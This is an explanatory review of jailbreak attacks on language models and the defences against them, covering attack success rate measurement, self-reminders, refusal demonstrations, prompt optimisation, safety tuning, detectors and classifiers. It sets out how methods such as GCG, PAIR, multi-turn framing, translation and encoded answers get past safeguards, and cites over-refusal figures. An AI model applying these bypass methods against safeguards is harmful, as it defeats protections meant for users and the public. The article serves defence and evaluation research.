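# Jailbreak defences for language models: practical methods, certified guarantees and the transfer of adversarial prompts

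## Jailbreaks, attack success rates and the meaning of a certificate

A large language model learns to write by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. Much of that text comes from the internet, and some of it explains how to commit fraud or hurt people. Developers therefore add a stage called safety training, in which they tune the model on example answers and on human preferences between answers until it declines harmful requests and still helps with ordinary ones. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, observed that this works at least on the surface, since public chatbots refuse obviously inappropriate requests when asked directly. They also described it as an after-the-fact repair of a model that can already produce the harmful text.

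A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a safety-trained model comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), describes the procedure formally. The attacker starts from a request that the model refuses, transforms it into another prompt and sends that to the model. A judge, which may be a person, a simple rule or another language model, then decides whether the answer fulfils the original request rather than the transformed prompt, which may no longer show what the attacker wanted.

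An empirical defence has measured results on chosen attacks but no proof, while a certified defence has a proof that a bound on failure holds for every attack that meets stated conditions.

### How attacks differ

Token-level attacks use an automated search to choose which tokens to add or change, and the result often reads as nonsense. The standard example is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), from Zou and colleagues, which attaches a string of tokens to the request and repeatedly swaps tokens in it to make an affirmative answer more likely. The search takes about 256,000 queries per request, according to *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024).

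Other attacks use a second language model to write the prompts. In Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), an attacker model drafts a prompt, then revises it using the target's reply and a judge's score. Against Vicuna, an open model tuned on ChatGPT's answers, Chao and colleagues needed 34 queries on average.

PAIR's prompts are semantic attacks, written in fluent English and effective because of the framing or meaning of the whole prompt. People also write such prompts by hand, using fictional settings, assumed roles or ordinary persuasion. Multi-turn attacks spread the framing over a conversation, adding context with each message. Most of the attacks that Xu and colleagues list work on the whole prompt and require only the ability to send text and read the reply.

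### What moves an attack success rate

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of attack attempts, or of harmful requests, that end in a harmful answer according to a stated judge. Changing only the judge can move the ASR from one end of the scale to the other. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small open models with 50 requests each. They scored the answers with a check for stock refusal phrases, with a classifier trained on human preferences, and with a larger language model that graded each answer for refusal, specificity and convincingness. The averages over the three models for some of the attacks are as follows.

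| Attack | No refusal phrase found | Trained classifier | Larger model as grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into languages with little training text | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Persuasive rewriting | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Request left unchanged | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation ranks first of the eight attacks on the phrase check and last under the grader. Nguyen and colleagues read Vicuna's 50 final answers and found that 31 just translated the request back into English, which neither refuses the request nor helps an attacker. The study is small, nobody has validated its grader in this setting, and Nguyen and colleagues claim no statistical significance, but the 93-point gap between the two measures on this attack is still hard to attribute to noise.

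Automated judges do well on some material. Chao and colleagues had three experts label 300 prompts and answers, and Llama-3-70B, with a suitable instruction, matched the majority label 90.7% of the time, against 56.0% for phrase matching. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that four published judges barely beat chance against human labels. Part of the difference comes from which answers were labelled. The labellers in the second study saw only answers that one automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right. Even so, by the paper's counts, people found harm in only 1,437 of those 6,642 flagged answers, about 22%. An attack that samples thousands of answers and keeps the one with the highest score will collect many such false alarms.

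Judge error can also make two equally safe models look different. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the expected result of a one-attempt test as

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Take two models with α = 50%. On one, the judge catches 90% of successes and raises false alarms on 30% of failures; on the other, the figures are 76% and 16%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both models, yet the expected ASRs are 60% and 46%.

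Attack success rates also depend on the set of requests. AdvBench, from Zou and colleagues, holds 520 requests, some of them near-duplicates, and Nguyen and colleagues used a cleaned subset of 50. *HarmBench* (2024) compared 18 attack methods on 33 models, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* took its 100 requests from HarmBench's test set of 400. JailbreakBench has 100 requests, 55 of them new and the rest from earlier sets. GCG scored lower there than in previous papers, and Chao and colleagues attribute this mainly to harder requests and a stricter judge. Some sets include requests that are hardly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the 160 "harmful" requests in one large comparison and found questions about how to use dating apps. They judged that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one in ten of the requests in the comparison's political activities category.

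JailbreakBench also pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic, to measure over-refusal, the refusal or blocking of harmless requests. With no added defence, Llama-2 refused more than 60% of the harmless requests and Vicuna refused 9%. Some of Llama-2's resistance to attack may therefore come from a general tendency to refuse requests.

### Many attempts, and none that succeed

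An ASR is usually the share of requests broken, where a request counts as broken if any permitted attempt succeeds. It can therefore rise sharply with the number of attempts, even when the risk per attempt stays the same. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

Published comparisons have mixed success rates for single attempts with success rates for the best of many. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a paper that reported 89% for its own method and 31% for GCG. The paper counted the best of 392 answers per request for its own method, but only one answer per request for GCG. A 1% chance of success per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 attempts.

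This arithmetic assumes that every request has the same chance of success, but real requests differ. Suppose that one request in a hundred always succeeds and the other 99 never do. The success rate for a single attempt is again 1%, but it stays at 1% after a hundred attempts. The effect of repeated attempts on a given model therefore has to be measured. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2. With one attempt each, no judge found a success. With 100 attempts each, the grading model counted successes on half of the requests, compared with about 42% in an informal reading by hand.

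A defence that stops all 50 attacks in a test could still have a true failure rate as high as about 5.8%, at 95% confidence. If the true failure rate is r, the probability of stopping all 50 attacks is (1 − r)^50. Setting that probability to 5% gives r = 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or about 5.8%.

Larger tests narrow the range slowly. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that ruling out a 1% attack success rate to the same standard takes 299 clean trials. By the same arithmetic, ruling out a 0.1% rate takes about 3,000. A clean result from a benchmark of ordinary size is still good evidence about common failures, but it is very weak evidence about rare ones. A defence that fails 1% of the time will pass a 50-attack test about three times in five, yet an attacker who makes a hundred independent attempts will break it nearly two times in three.

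### Who chooses the attacks

The 5.8% bound on the failure rate also applies only to the pool of attacks that the 50 came from, and only if they were drawn at random. A real attacker can look for prompts outside that pool.

Static evaluation tests a defence on attack prompts created without that defence in mind, typically from a published list. An adaptive attack is designed or optimised against the particular defence under test. Chao and colleagues, whose benchmark replays prompts found on undefended models, acknowledge that this gives only a lower bound on the worst-case ASR. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that relying on fixed lists, or on generic attacks with small budgets, is a flawed way to evaluate defences. They take their standard from computer security, where testers assume that the attacker knows the design and has plenty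 of computing power.

What an attacker can do also depends on access, and Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels. An attacker with the model's weights can compute gradients, which GCG requires. An attacker with output scores, the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens, can see whether a change to the prompt helped even when the model still refuses. An attacker with text access sees only the model's replies, which is enough for PAIR and for people who devise prompts themselves. This attacker can also try a prompt that someone else developed on a different model.

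### What a certificate claims

A certificate covers every attack in a set defined in advance, rather than only the attacks that were tested. It is a claim of the form "for every attack in set A, failure is at most p".

Suppose a certificate covers every prompt in a set A, which contains all the prompts that anyone can make by adding exactly 20 tokens to the end of a given harmful request. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, A contains about 10^90 prompts. Testing could cover only a tiny fraction of them, whereas a proof covers them all, including those no one has tried. Even an adaptive attacker who knows everything about the defence cannot beat the bound with prompts in A, but the proof guarantees nothing about prompts outside it.

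Certificates for jailbreak defences draw the boundary of A with three kinds of condition:

- **A bound on the length of the added text.** The attacker leaves the harmful request intact and adds no more than a fixed number of tokens to it.
- **An assumption that the attack is fragile.** The attack stops working once random changes have altered enough of its characters.
- **A limit on the number of edited tokens.** The attacker may change the original prompt, but only in so many places.

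One can count added tokens and edits, but fragility is a claim about how attacks behave on real models. A certificate that assumes fragility therefore depends on evidence from outside its proof.

In a certificate, "failure" may mean that the model gives a harmful answer, or only that a detector misses a harmful prompt. If the bound p rests on a measurement from a sample, the sampling arithmetic above applies to it too. A true certificate can still be useless. A system that refuses every prompt has one with p = 0 against all possible attacks, so certified defences have to report over-refusal, as empirical ones do.

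### Two disputes

Practical defenders hold that a defence is worth deploying if tests show that it makes a frequent failure rare with little effect on ordinary users, even without a proof. Certifiers reply that a measured success lasts only until somebody invents the next attack, and that only a proof holds against new attacks. Critics of both ask who chose the attacks in the test and which attacks the proof covers. Nasr and colleagues, who broke 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, question the testing. The doubt about proofs has a precedent in computer vision. Zou and colleagues recall that the best defences against adversarial inputs in that field were almost never used in practice because they were slow, made the models worse at their ordinary work, and usually stopped only a narrowly defined kind of attack.

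A second dispute is whether adversarial prompts transfer, that is, whether they succeed on a model, request or template other than the one they were made for. Early results vary widely. Zou and colleagues reported success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for suffixes they had made on open models. Chao and colleagues used different requests and a different judge, and measured 47% on GPT-3.5 and 4% on GPT-4 for GCG suffixes made on Vicuna.

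If adversarial prompts transfer well between models, keeping a model's weights secret gives it little protection, because an attacker can run the gradient search on an open model and use the resulting prompts on the secret one. If they transfer badly, a static test built from other models' jailbreaks consists largely of prompts that would have failed even without the defence, so the test overstates the defence's effect. Transfer also matters for certified defences, since prompts that work on several models may not be as fragile as some of the proofs assume.

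## The case for safety reminders and demonstrations in the prompt

Many companies that offer a chatbot use a model that another company trained and hosts. They can only send it text and get text back, so they cannot retrain it or look inside it. But they control the text around each user's message, including the system prompt, a set of instructions that the model reads before the conversation begins. They can use a defence made only of such text with any model they can access, and it adds little to the cost of a request. They can also rewrite it the same day if a new jailbreak starts to circulate.

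Such a defence is plausible because many semantic jailbreaks exploit a model's tendency to follow instructions, for instance by assigning it a character with no rules. Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, proposed using the same tendency for defence. They reasoned that if a user's text can put a model into an unrestricted role, the operator's text should be able to keep it in a responsible one.

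### Self-reminders

The operator places the user's message, unchanged and with any jailbreak it contains, between two instructions. The first tells ChatGPT to answer the coming query responsibly and avoid harmful or misleading content, and the second repeats this reminder. The defence weakened when Xie and colleagues removed either instruction, though the first was more useful than the second.

They took 76 jailbreak prompts from a public website, set aside two that needed manual adjustment, and kept the 58 that succeeded more than 20% of the time on undefended ChatGPT, which ran GPT-3.5 at the time. They combined each prompt with each of ten harmful instructions, for a total of 580 attacks, and ran all of them five times. The reminder cut the average ASR from 67.21% to 19.34%.

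The selected prompts were already known to work on this model, so jailbreaks in general would succeed less than 67% of the time. The comparison is fair because the model faced the same 580 prompts with and without the defence. But people had written those prompts without the reminder in mind, so this was a static evaluation.

Requests for misinformation got past the reminder more often than requests for things like blackmail letters, which contain obvious signs of bad intent. In a separate experiment, Xie and colleagues tried to make ChatGPT reveal email addresses from a public archive of company mail. For addresses at the company's own domain, the reminder cut the success rate of a single jailbreak prompt from 62.6% to 21.0%. The success rate of a multi-step version, which included a made-up reply from ChatGPT accepting its new role, fell only from 93.2% to 80.0%.

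The reminder did little harm to ChatGPT's performance on ordinary tasks. Across eight language-understanding tasks and four summarisation, translation and question-answering tasks, most scores moved by a point or two in either direction. The largest drop, from 72.9% to 69.0%, came on a task with a "neutral" option, perhaps because the reminder made ChatGPT more cautious. ChatGPT also added more remarks about its responsibilities as an AI, which Xie and colleagues acknowledge could annoy users.

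### Demonstrations of refusal

Language models can learn a task from a few worked examples in the prompt, without changes to their weights. In *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) used this ability in a method they call in-context defence. The operator collects a few harmful requests, gives them directly to a safety-trained model, and keeps the refusals. The operator then places these pairs of requests and refusals before every user's query, as if they were earlier turns of the conversation. The pairs don't need to be about the same subject as the query.

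Their argument for why one or two examples might be enough treats the model as a mixture of a harmful part and a safe part:

P = λP_H + (1 − λ)P_S,

where P_H and P_S are the answer distributions of the harmful and safe parts, and λ is the weight on the harmful one. Safety training makes λ small but not zero. Every refusal in the prompt is evidence that the safe part is producing the answers, because a refusal is much more likely under P_S than under P_H. Suppose it is at least e^Δ times as likely. After k refusals, the odds of the harmful part against the safe part are then at most

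λ/(1 − λ) × e^(−kΔ).

If λ is 0.1 and each refusal is ten times as likely under the safe part, the odds start at 1 to 9, drop to 1 to 90 after one demonstration, and to 1 to 900 after two. The theorem in the paper puts this as a sufficient number of demonstrations. To bring the expected harmfulness within ε of the purely safe part's, it is enough that

k ≥ (1/Δ)(ln 2 + ln(1/(1 − λ)) + ln(1/ε)).

The required number grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, so a few examples go a long way.

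The proof also assumes that requests are equally likely under both parts and that earlier conversation does not change how either part answers a given request. The second assumption is hard to accept here, since a jailbreak may be the kind of context that makes an otherwise safe model give a harmful answer. The theorem is better read as an explanation of why demonstrations shift a model's behaviour than as a guarantee against jailbreaks.

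Wei and colleagues tested the defence on AdvBench requests with zero, one and two demonstrations. The GCG suffixes in this test came from other models. Two automatic judges scored the answers, and a person settled their disagreements.

| Model | GCG: none | GCG: one | GCG: two | PAIR: none | PAIR: one | PAIR: two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 60% | 12% | 4% | 59% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-2 | 21% | 0% | 0% | 26% | 16% | 2% |
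| Qwen | 35% | 22% | 21% | 43% | 14% | 12% |
| GPT-4 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 8% | 2% |

The first demonstration usually accounts for most of the drop in ASR, as the theory would suggest. The exception is Llama-2 under PAIR, where the second demonstration lowered ASR more. Even two demonstrations did little to protect Vicuna against PAIR, which suggests that a fluent, tailored prompt can outweigh the examples.

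Harmful demonstrations, which show the model complying, work by the same logic. An attacker with room for many of them can outnumber the operator's refusals. On Vicuna, two refusals lowered the attack success rate from 8% to 1% against one harmful demonstration, but only from 87% to 56% against ten.

Wei and colleagues found almost no loss of performance on harmless tasks. With two demonstrations, Vicuna's average on a set of language-understanding tasks went from 70.3 to 69.8 and GPT-4's from 88.1 to 89.4. On MT-Bench, which grades conversational answers out of ten, Vicuna fell from 6.68 to 6.59 while GPT-4 rose from 8.89 to 9.24. Running time increased by 2% on Vicuna and by less than 1% on GPT-4. They conclude that the defence avoids the false alarms of filters, but these tests don't establish that, because neither benchmark concentrates on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones,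 where over-refusal is most likely.

### Ranking safety above helpfulness

An instruction to be safe doesn't tell a model what to do when safety and helpfulness conflict. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization*, consider this conflict a main reason why jailbreaks succeed. Their prompt tells the model to put safety first and gives two examples, a harmless question with a helpful answer and a harmful one with a refusal. Before each answer, the model writes a short analysis of whether following the user would violate this priority. The operator can hide the analysis.

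Against 50 jailbreak prompts combined with 20 harmful questions, this defence lowered ChatGPT's ASR from 66.4% to 3.6%. The self-reminder lowered it to 28.1% in the same test, so the earlier result held up reasonably well with different prompts and a different judge. Both additions to the bare instruction contributed, since the ASR was 10.8% without the examples and 10.5% without the written analysis.

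The defence reduced answer quality more than the simpler defences did, mostly on weaker models. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers to 80 harmless questions with those of an older OpenAI model. With the defence, ChatGPT's win rate fell from 96.3% to 87.5%, and the win rate of Vicuna-7B, the smallest Vicuna they tested, fell from 72.5% to 50.0%. They attributed part of the drop to shorter answers. An operator with a small model might well find the drop too large.

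### Searching for a protective text

The defences so far use wording that a person chose. Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, let a search choose it. Robust prompt optimisation (RPO) looks for a string of 20 tokens that the operator adds after each user's message. Written with s for this string, the objective is

minimise over s: L_safe(x*, s), where x* is the x in A that minimises L_adv(x, s).

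A is the set of available jailbroken versions of a request. L_safe is small when the model is likely to refuse, and L_adv is small when it is likely to give the harmful answer. The search alternates between finding the jailbreak that works best against the current string and changing the string's tokens to make a refusal of that jailbreak more likely. Choosing the worst case each time is meant to prevent the string from working against only one attack.

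Zhou and colleagues ran the search on Llama-2-7B with 25 AdvBench requests and three kinds of jailbreak, including GCG and PAIR. They then used the resulting string on other models. On JailbreakBench, PAIR's attack success rate dropped from 50% to 6% on GPT-4 and from 76% to 6% on GPT-3.5, and GCG's dropped to 0% on all six models. An operator could therefore run the search once on an open model and use the result on one whose weights are secret.

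The same string was much less effective on HarmBench. The average success rate of six attacks fell from 19.2% to 15.7% on GPT-4 and from 27.2% to 18.5% on GPT-3.5. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker result to attacks and types of request that the search had not covered. New attacks cannot be the whole explanation, because the search included PAIR, and PAIR's success rate on GPT-4 still fell only from 33.8% to 31.2%. The two benchmarks also used different requests and judges, and the reported numbers do not separate the effects of these differences.

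The paper also contains a theorem about attacks outside the search, but it gives little assurance, so RPO remains an empirical defence. As printed, the theorem's lower bound on the defence's benefit rises with the probability that the new attack is stronger than the old ones, whereas the accompanying text states the opposite, which is far more plausible.

The defence takes little compute to run, but it lowers answer quality somewhat. MT-Bench scores fell from 9.32 to 9.20 on GPT-4 and from 6.57 to 5.96 on Vicuna. Models sometimes mentioned the strange string in their replies, mainly when the user's request was short, so Zhou and colleagues suggest adding the string only to longer requests.

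### Models with little refusal training

The main objection to all these methods is that a reminder can only call on refusal behaviour the model already has. Xie and colleagues concede much of this. Their reminder cut the ASR from 20.00% to 4.65% on GPT-4 and from 14.17% to 4.97% on Llama-2, but only from 86.69% to 69.62% on Vicuna, whose developers had put little emphasis on safety. Zhou and colleagues likewise think RPO strengthens an existing tendency to refuse and adds no new mechanism. On Vicuna, their string lowered the ASR of handwritten jailbreaks only from 79% to 70%.

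A lack of refusal training does not explain everything, though. On the same Vicuna model, RPO cut PAIR's success rate from 82% to 16%. Goal prioritisation also worked much better on larger versions of Vicuna. Zhang and colleagues found that it reduced attack success from 57.8% to 35.0% on the 7-billion-parameter version and from 68.2% to 19.2% on the 33-billion-parameter one. They think stronger models are better at following defensive instructions, just as they are at following complicated harmful ones. If so, a capable model can benefit from a good defensive instruction even if it has had little refusal training.

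More recent small models still differ greatly under the same kind of defence. In *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026) gave open models a system prompt with explicit safety rules and a statement that users cannot override them, then sent each model 74 elaborate jailbreak prompts. Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, a reasoning model, almost never complied, while Llama-3.2-3B complied about 39% of the time. Llama-3.2-3B had also done worst of the three without a defence, but that test used different prompts, so the two results can't be compared to estimate how much the safety rules helped. The pattern still fits the view that a model's training determines much of the result.

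The objection is less serious than it sounds for an operator who uses a well-trained commercial model, because the model already refuses harmful requests that are made plainly. The reminder only has to stop a jailbreak from suppressing that refusal. An operator who deploys an open model with weak safety training has much less reason to rely on a reminder.

### The wording of the defence, and reasoning models

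A defence that relies on a prompt might fail if the wording changes. Zhang and colleagues tested goal prioritisation with seven versions of its prompt and found an average ASR of 4.5% on ChatGPT, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, and 22.5% on Vicuna-13B, with a standard deviation of 5.8. These results are limited evidence of robustness to rewording, because only two of the seven versions reworded the instruction. Four others replaced one of the examples, and the seventh was the original. Xie and colleagues also varied their reminder. Praise worked slightly better than a plain reminder or a warning, and a version that GPT-4 had revised using test results worked better than the handwritten one. Every version they tried worked better than no defence.

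Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report larger differences in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*. They compared a role prompt, which tells the model it is a safe and harmless assistant, with a task prompt, which tells it that its task is to give safe answers. Both prompts also tell the model to refuse harmful requests. They tested each prompt alone and with three demonstrations of refusal, against six fixed jailbreak templates applied to the AdvBench requests. The "thinking" row below shows results for Qwen3-8B in a mode where it reasons at length before it answers. The figures are ASRs, calculated as 100% minus the share of safe answers.

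| Model | No defence | Role prompt | Role + refusals | Task prompt | Task + refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 13.5% | 4.5% | 2.3% | 7.3% | 7.2% |
| Pangu-7B | 15.7% | 5.1% | 1.2% | 4.0% | 7.4% |
| Qwen-7B | 21.0% | 5.4% | 0.9% | 3.5% | 17.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.4% | 1.2% | 3.1% | 6.9% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 48.0% | 9.2% | 22.4% | 22.6% | 38.5% |

Either prompt alone helped every model, but adding demonstrations was much less dependable. Demonstrations made the role prompt more effective on three models and less effective on both versions of Qwen3-8B. They made the task prompt less effective on four of the five models. Wang and colleagues suggest that examples reinforce a role but draw attention away from a task description. That explanation does not fit all their data, since three harmless question-and-answer pairs made the task prompt more effective on Qwen3-8B.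 These results do not contradict the earlier success of in-context defence, because Wang and colleagues did not test demonstrations without one of the two prompts. The results do show that two defences that each work alone can interfere with each other.

The thinking mode doubled the undefended ASR, and Wang and colleagues suspect that each step of reasoning gives a jailbreak another chance to steer the model. Yet goal prioritisation worked better when ChatGPT wrote a short analysis first, perhaps because the defence prompt told it to consider whether the request conflicted with safety. In thinking mode, the role prompt still removed about four fifths of the successful attacks, a large gain for a couple of sentences. But adding three refusals to it more than doubled the remaining ASR, so an operator has to test the exact combination of text and model that users will face.

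## The case for safety tuning and detectors

A reminder in the prompt can only trigger refusals that a model has already learned. A developer who controls the weights can tune the model to refuse more reliably. Anyone who runs a model can also add a detector, which scores requests or answers and blocks those that look harmful. Supporters of these defences accept that either can fail, but argue that together they make working jailbreaks rare and hard to find, and that developers can repair both after somebody finds one.

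### What safety tuning changes

The simplest kind of safety tuning uses examples of refusal. Developers pair harmful requests with suitable refusals and adjust the weights to make those refusals more likely. For a request x and a refusal y with tokens y_1 to y_m, training minimises

L(x, y) = −Σ log p(y_i | x, y_1, …, y_{i−1}),

where the sum runs over the tokens of the refusal. Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*, note that attacks such as GCG minimise the same loss with a harmful answer as y, changing the prompt x instead of the weights.

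In preference training, people, or a model that applies written principles, judge which of two answers to a request is better, and the model being trained becomes more likely to give answers like the preferred one. Comparisons on harmless requests can penalise needless refusals, so this method can also teach a model when to help.

Adversarial training adds known jailbreaks to the training examples. In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) deliberately used it only to stop a model from giving detailed, working instructions for a bomb. They tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse 3,725 attack prompts from HarmBench while still answering ordinary requests. A classifier flagged as harmful 338 answers that PAIR drew from the original model, but only one from three tuned versions combined, and that one was a false alarm.

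The training generalised poorly to a different style of attack. Wang and colleagues point out that PAIR's prompts resemble the HarmBench prompts. A question they wrote by hand still got dangerous answers from the three versions in one, five and six of ten attempts. A larger share of attack data also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

Circuit breakers act on a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes a token. Training disrupts the activations that lead to harmful output and is meant to leave those for ordinary text unchanged. A model that has started a harmful answer should then be unable to continue it coherently. Developers need not foresee every prompt, provided that different jailbreaks lead to similar activations. Xu and colleagues tested circuit breakers on Mistral-7B, a small open model, and found that they eliminated between 23% and 97%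 of successful attacks, depending on the attack method. The defence added no tokens to a request and slightly reduced accuracy on ordinary tasks.

Developers can also train a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers, a method called deliberative alignment. Xu and colleagues list it for OpenAI's o1-mini. The reasoning can help the model identify the purpose of a disguised request. The training on safety rules seems to matter more than the reasoning, since Qwen3-8B became easier to jailbreak when it reasoned at length.

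### How far models differ

Xu and colleagues ran 13 attacks on ten models without adding any defence of their own. The table gives the average ASR and the results for three of the attacks: a search guided by output probabilities, one that builds up to the request over several turns, and one that hides the request inside an ordinary-looking task.

| Model | Year | Average of 13 | Guided search | Multi-turn | Disguised task |
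|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 | 59.2% | 95.0% | 70.0% | 83.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 2023 | 61.9% | 91.0% | 76.0% | 91.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2024 | 56.6% | 96.0% | 79.5% | 82.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 2024 | 41.6% | 97.0% | 68.0% | 66.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 61.6% | 99.0% | 69.5% | 86.5% |
| o1-mini | 2024 | 16.8% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 68.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 2025 | 35.1% | 0.0% | 73.0% | 0.0% |
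| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2025 | 23.6% | 0.0% | 25.0% | 27.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 23.2% | 5.0% | 35.5% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2025 | 61.8% | 95.0% | 64.5% | 81.0% |

The guided search worked on more than 90% of requests for six models and on 5% or fewer for the other four, which is good evidence that developers can block at least some kinds of attack. But the averages understate the risk, because an attacker can choose the method that works best. Each of the ten models failed on more than 60% of requests under at least one of the 13 attacks.

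The differences between models probably depend more on what each developer did than on release date. Xu and colleagues describe them as a gap between older and newer generations, which doesn't fit their table very well. The model with the lowest average, o1-mini, dates from 2024, while Qwen3-235B came out in 2025 and did slightly worse than GPT-3.5 Turbo. It is also hard to credit tuning alone, since Xu and colleagues list "guardrails" among the safety measures for o1-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and outsiders could test these models only as complete services.

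All ten models are now old. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of two recent ones, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, using 7,826 harmful requests and four families of automated attack. A panel of three judge models rechecked every apparent success by majority vote. Both models resisted most attacks, and fixed methods of disguising the text almost never worked. Most successes came from attacks that revised their prompts over repeated attempts.

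Government testers have also found newer systems harder to break. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (December 2025) reports that the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many harmful requests, rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. The testers could still get around the safeguards of every system they tested.

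Repeated attempts can still greatly increase an attacker's chance of success against Claude Opus 4.6. In February 2026 VentureBeat reported the model's results on prompt injection, a related attack that hides hostile instructions in material a model handles during a task. When the model was operating a graphical interface without added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Over 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards. Rates for jailbreaks may differ.

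A model that gets better at refusing harmful requests can still become somewhat less helpful. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that, on tests of cyber-related coding requests, the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

### What a detector can measure

A detector can let a jailbreak through or block a harmless request. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, combine the two errors in one objective, which is to minimise

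Pr(a jailbreak prompt gets a harmful answer) + Pr(the detector blocks a harmless request).

This sum gives both rates the same weight, which few operators would want. Suppose a million requests include 100 jailbreaks. A detector with a false alarm rate of 1% would block about 10,000 harmless requests to stop at most 100 harmful ones. A detector for a popular chatbot therefore needs a very low false alarm rate.

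Perplexity filters measure how surprising a prompt is to a language model. For a prompt x of n tokens,

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1})),

and the filter blocks the prompt if the result exceeds a threshold. Some papers leave out the exponential, which changes the threshold but not which prompts exceed it. A typical GCG suffix scores very high because almost no ordinary text contains such a string. The signal disappears when the attacker writes fluent text, as PAIR does.

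Averaging can also hide a nonsense suffix in a long prompt. Suppose ordinary tokens have an average surprise (the negative logarithm above) of 3, and the 20 tokens of a suffix have an average of 10. The average for the whole prompt is 6.5 if 20 ordinary tokens come before the suffix, but only 3.35 if 380 do. A filter that scores short stretches separately avoids this problem, though it has more chances to raise a false alarm.

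Classifiers can be trained to detect harmful meaning. Meta's Llama Guard, for example, is a language model tuned to label text "safe" or "unsafe". Operators can run such a classifier on the request, the answer or both. The classifier detects text that resembles the harmful examples in its training data, so it can miss an unfamiliar subject, a harmless-sounding paraphrase or an encoded message.

A one-word label also doesn't show how close the decision was. Zhang, Hu and colleagues ask a model to grade the request from 0 to 9, then average the grades, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each digit. One prompt asks how malicious the request is, which gives an average of s⁺, and another asks how benign it is, which gives s⁻. The final score is ½s⁺ + ½(9 − s⁻). The second prompt is meant to correct for bias from the first prompt's framing.

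Other classifiers use a model's activations instead of text. Xu and colleagues found that harmless prompts formed a tight cluster in a late layer, while jailbreak prompts moved to a separate region. The simplest way to exploit such a separation is a linear probe,

p(harmful) = σ(w·h + b),

where h is a list of activations, training sets w and b, and σ converts the result into a probability. The signal disappears when a jailbreak produces activations like those of a harmless prompt. In Xu and colleagues' tests on Mistral-7B, a guard based on hidden states eliminated at least 96% of the successes of 11 attacks. It eliminated only 32% for the multi-turn attack and 20% for an attack that translated the request into other languages.

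An operator without access to activations may still see output probabilities. Candogan and colleagues found that a model usually has only one or two likely first tokens when it answers a harmless prompt, but more after a successful attack. They trained a classifier on the 50 largest values at each of the first five positions, which can be obtained in a single pass through the model. The classifier would have little evidence of a jailbreak that left the opening probabilities as concentrated as usual.

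Finally, an operator can check the finished answer. This has an advantage over checking the prompt, because the answer has to contain something useful to the attacker, however the attacker obtained it. The check fails if the model writes in a code that the attacker can decode, or if the attacker gathers harmless-looking pieces over many conversations. Waiting for the full answer is also slow, so some systems score it while the model writes.

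### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed tests of its own detectors. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about allowed and forbidden content. For example, the rules allow explaining school chemistry but forbid helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A model without safety training writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers then translate and paraphrase these texts, rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, ask a model to invent further attacks, and add harmless examples from contractors. They can cover a new threat by changing the rules and generating new training data.

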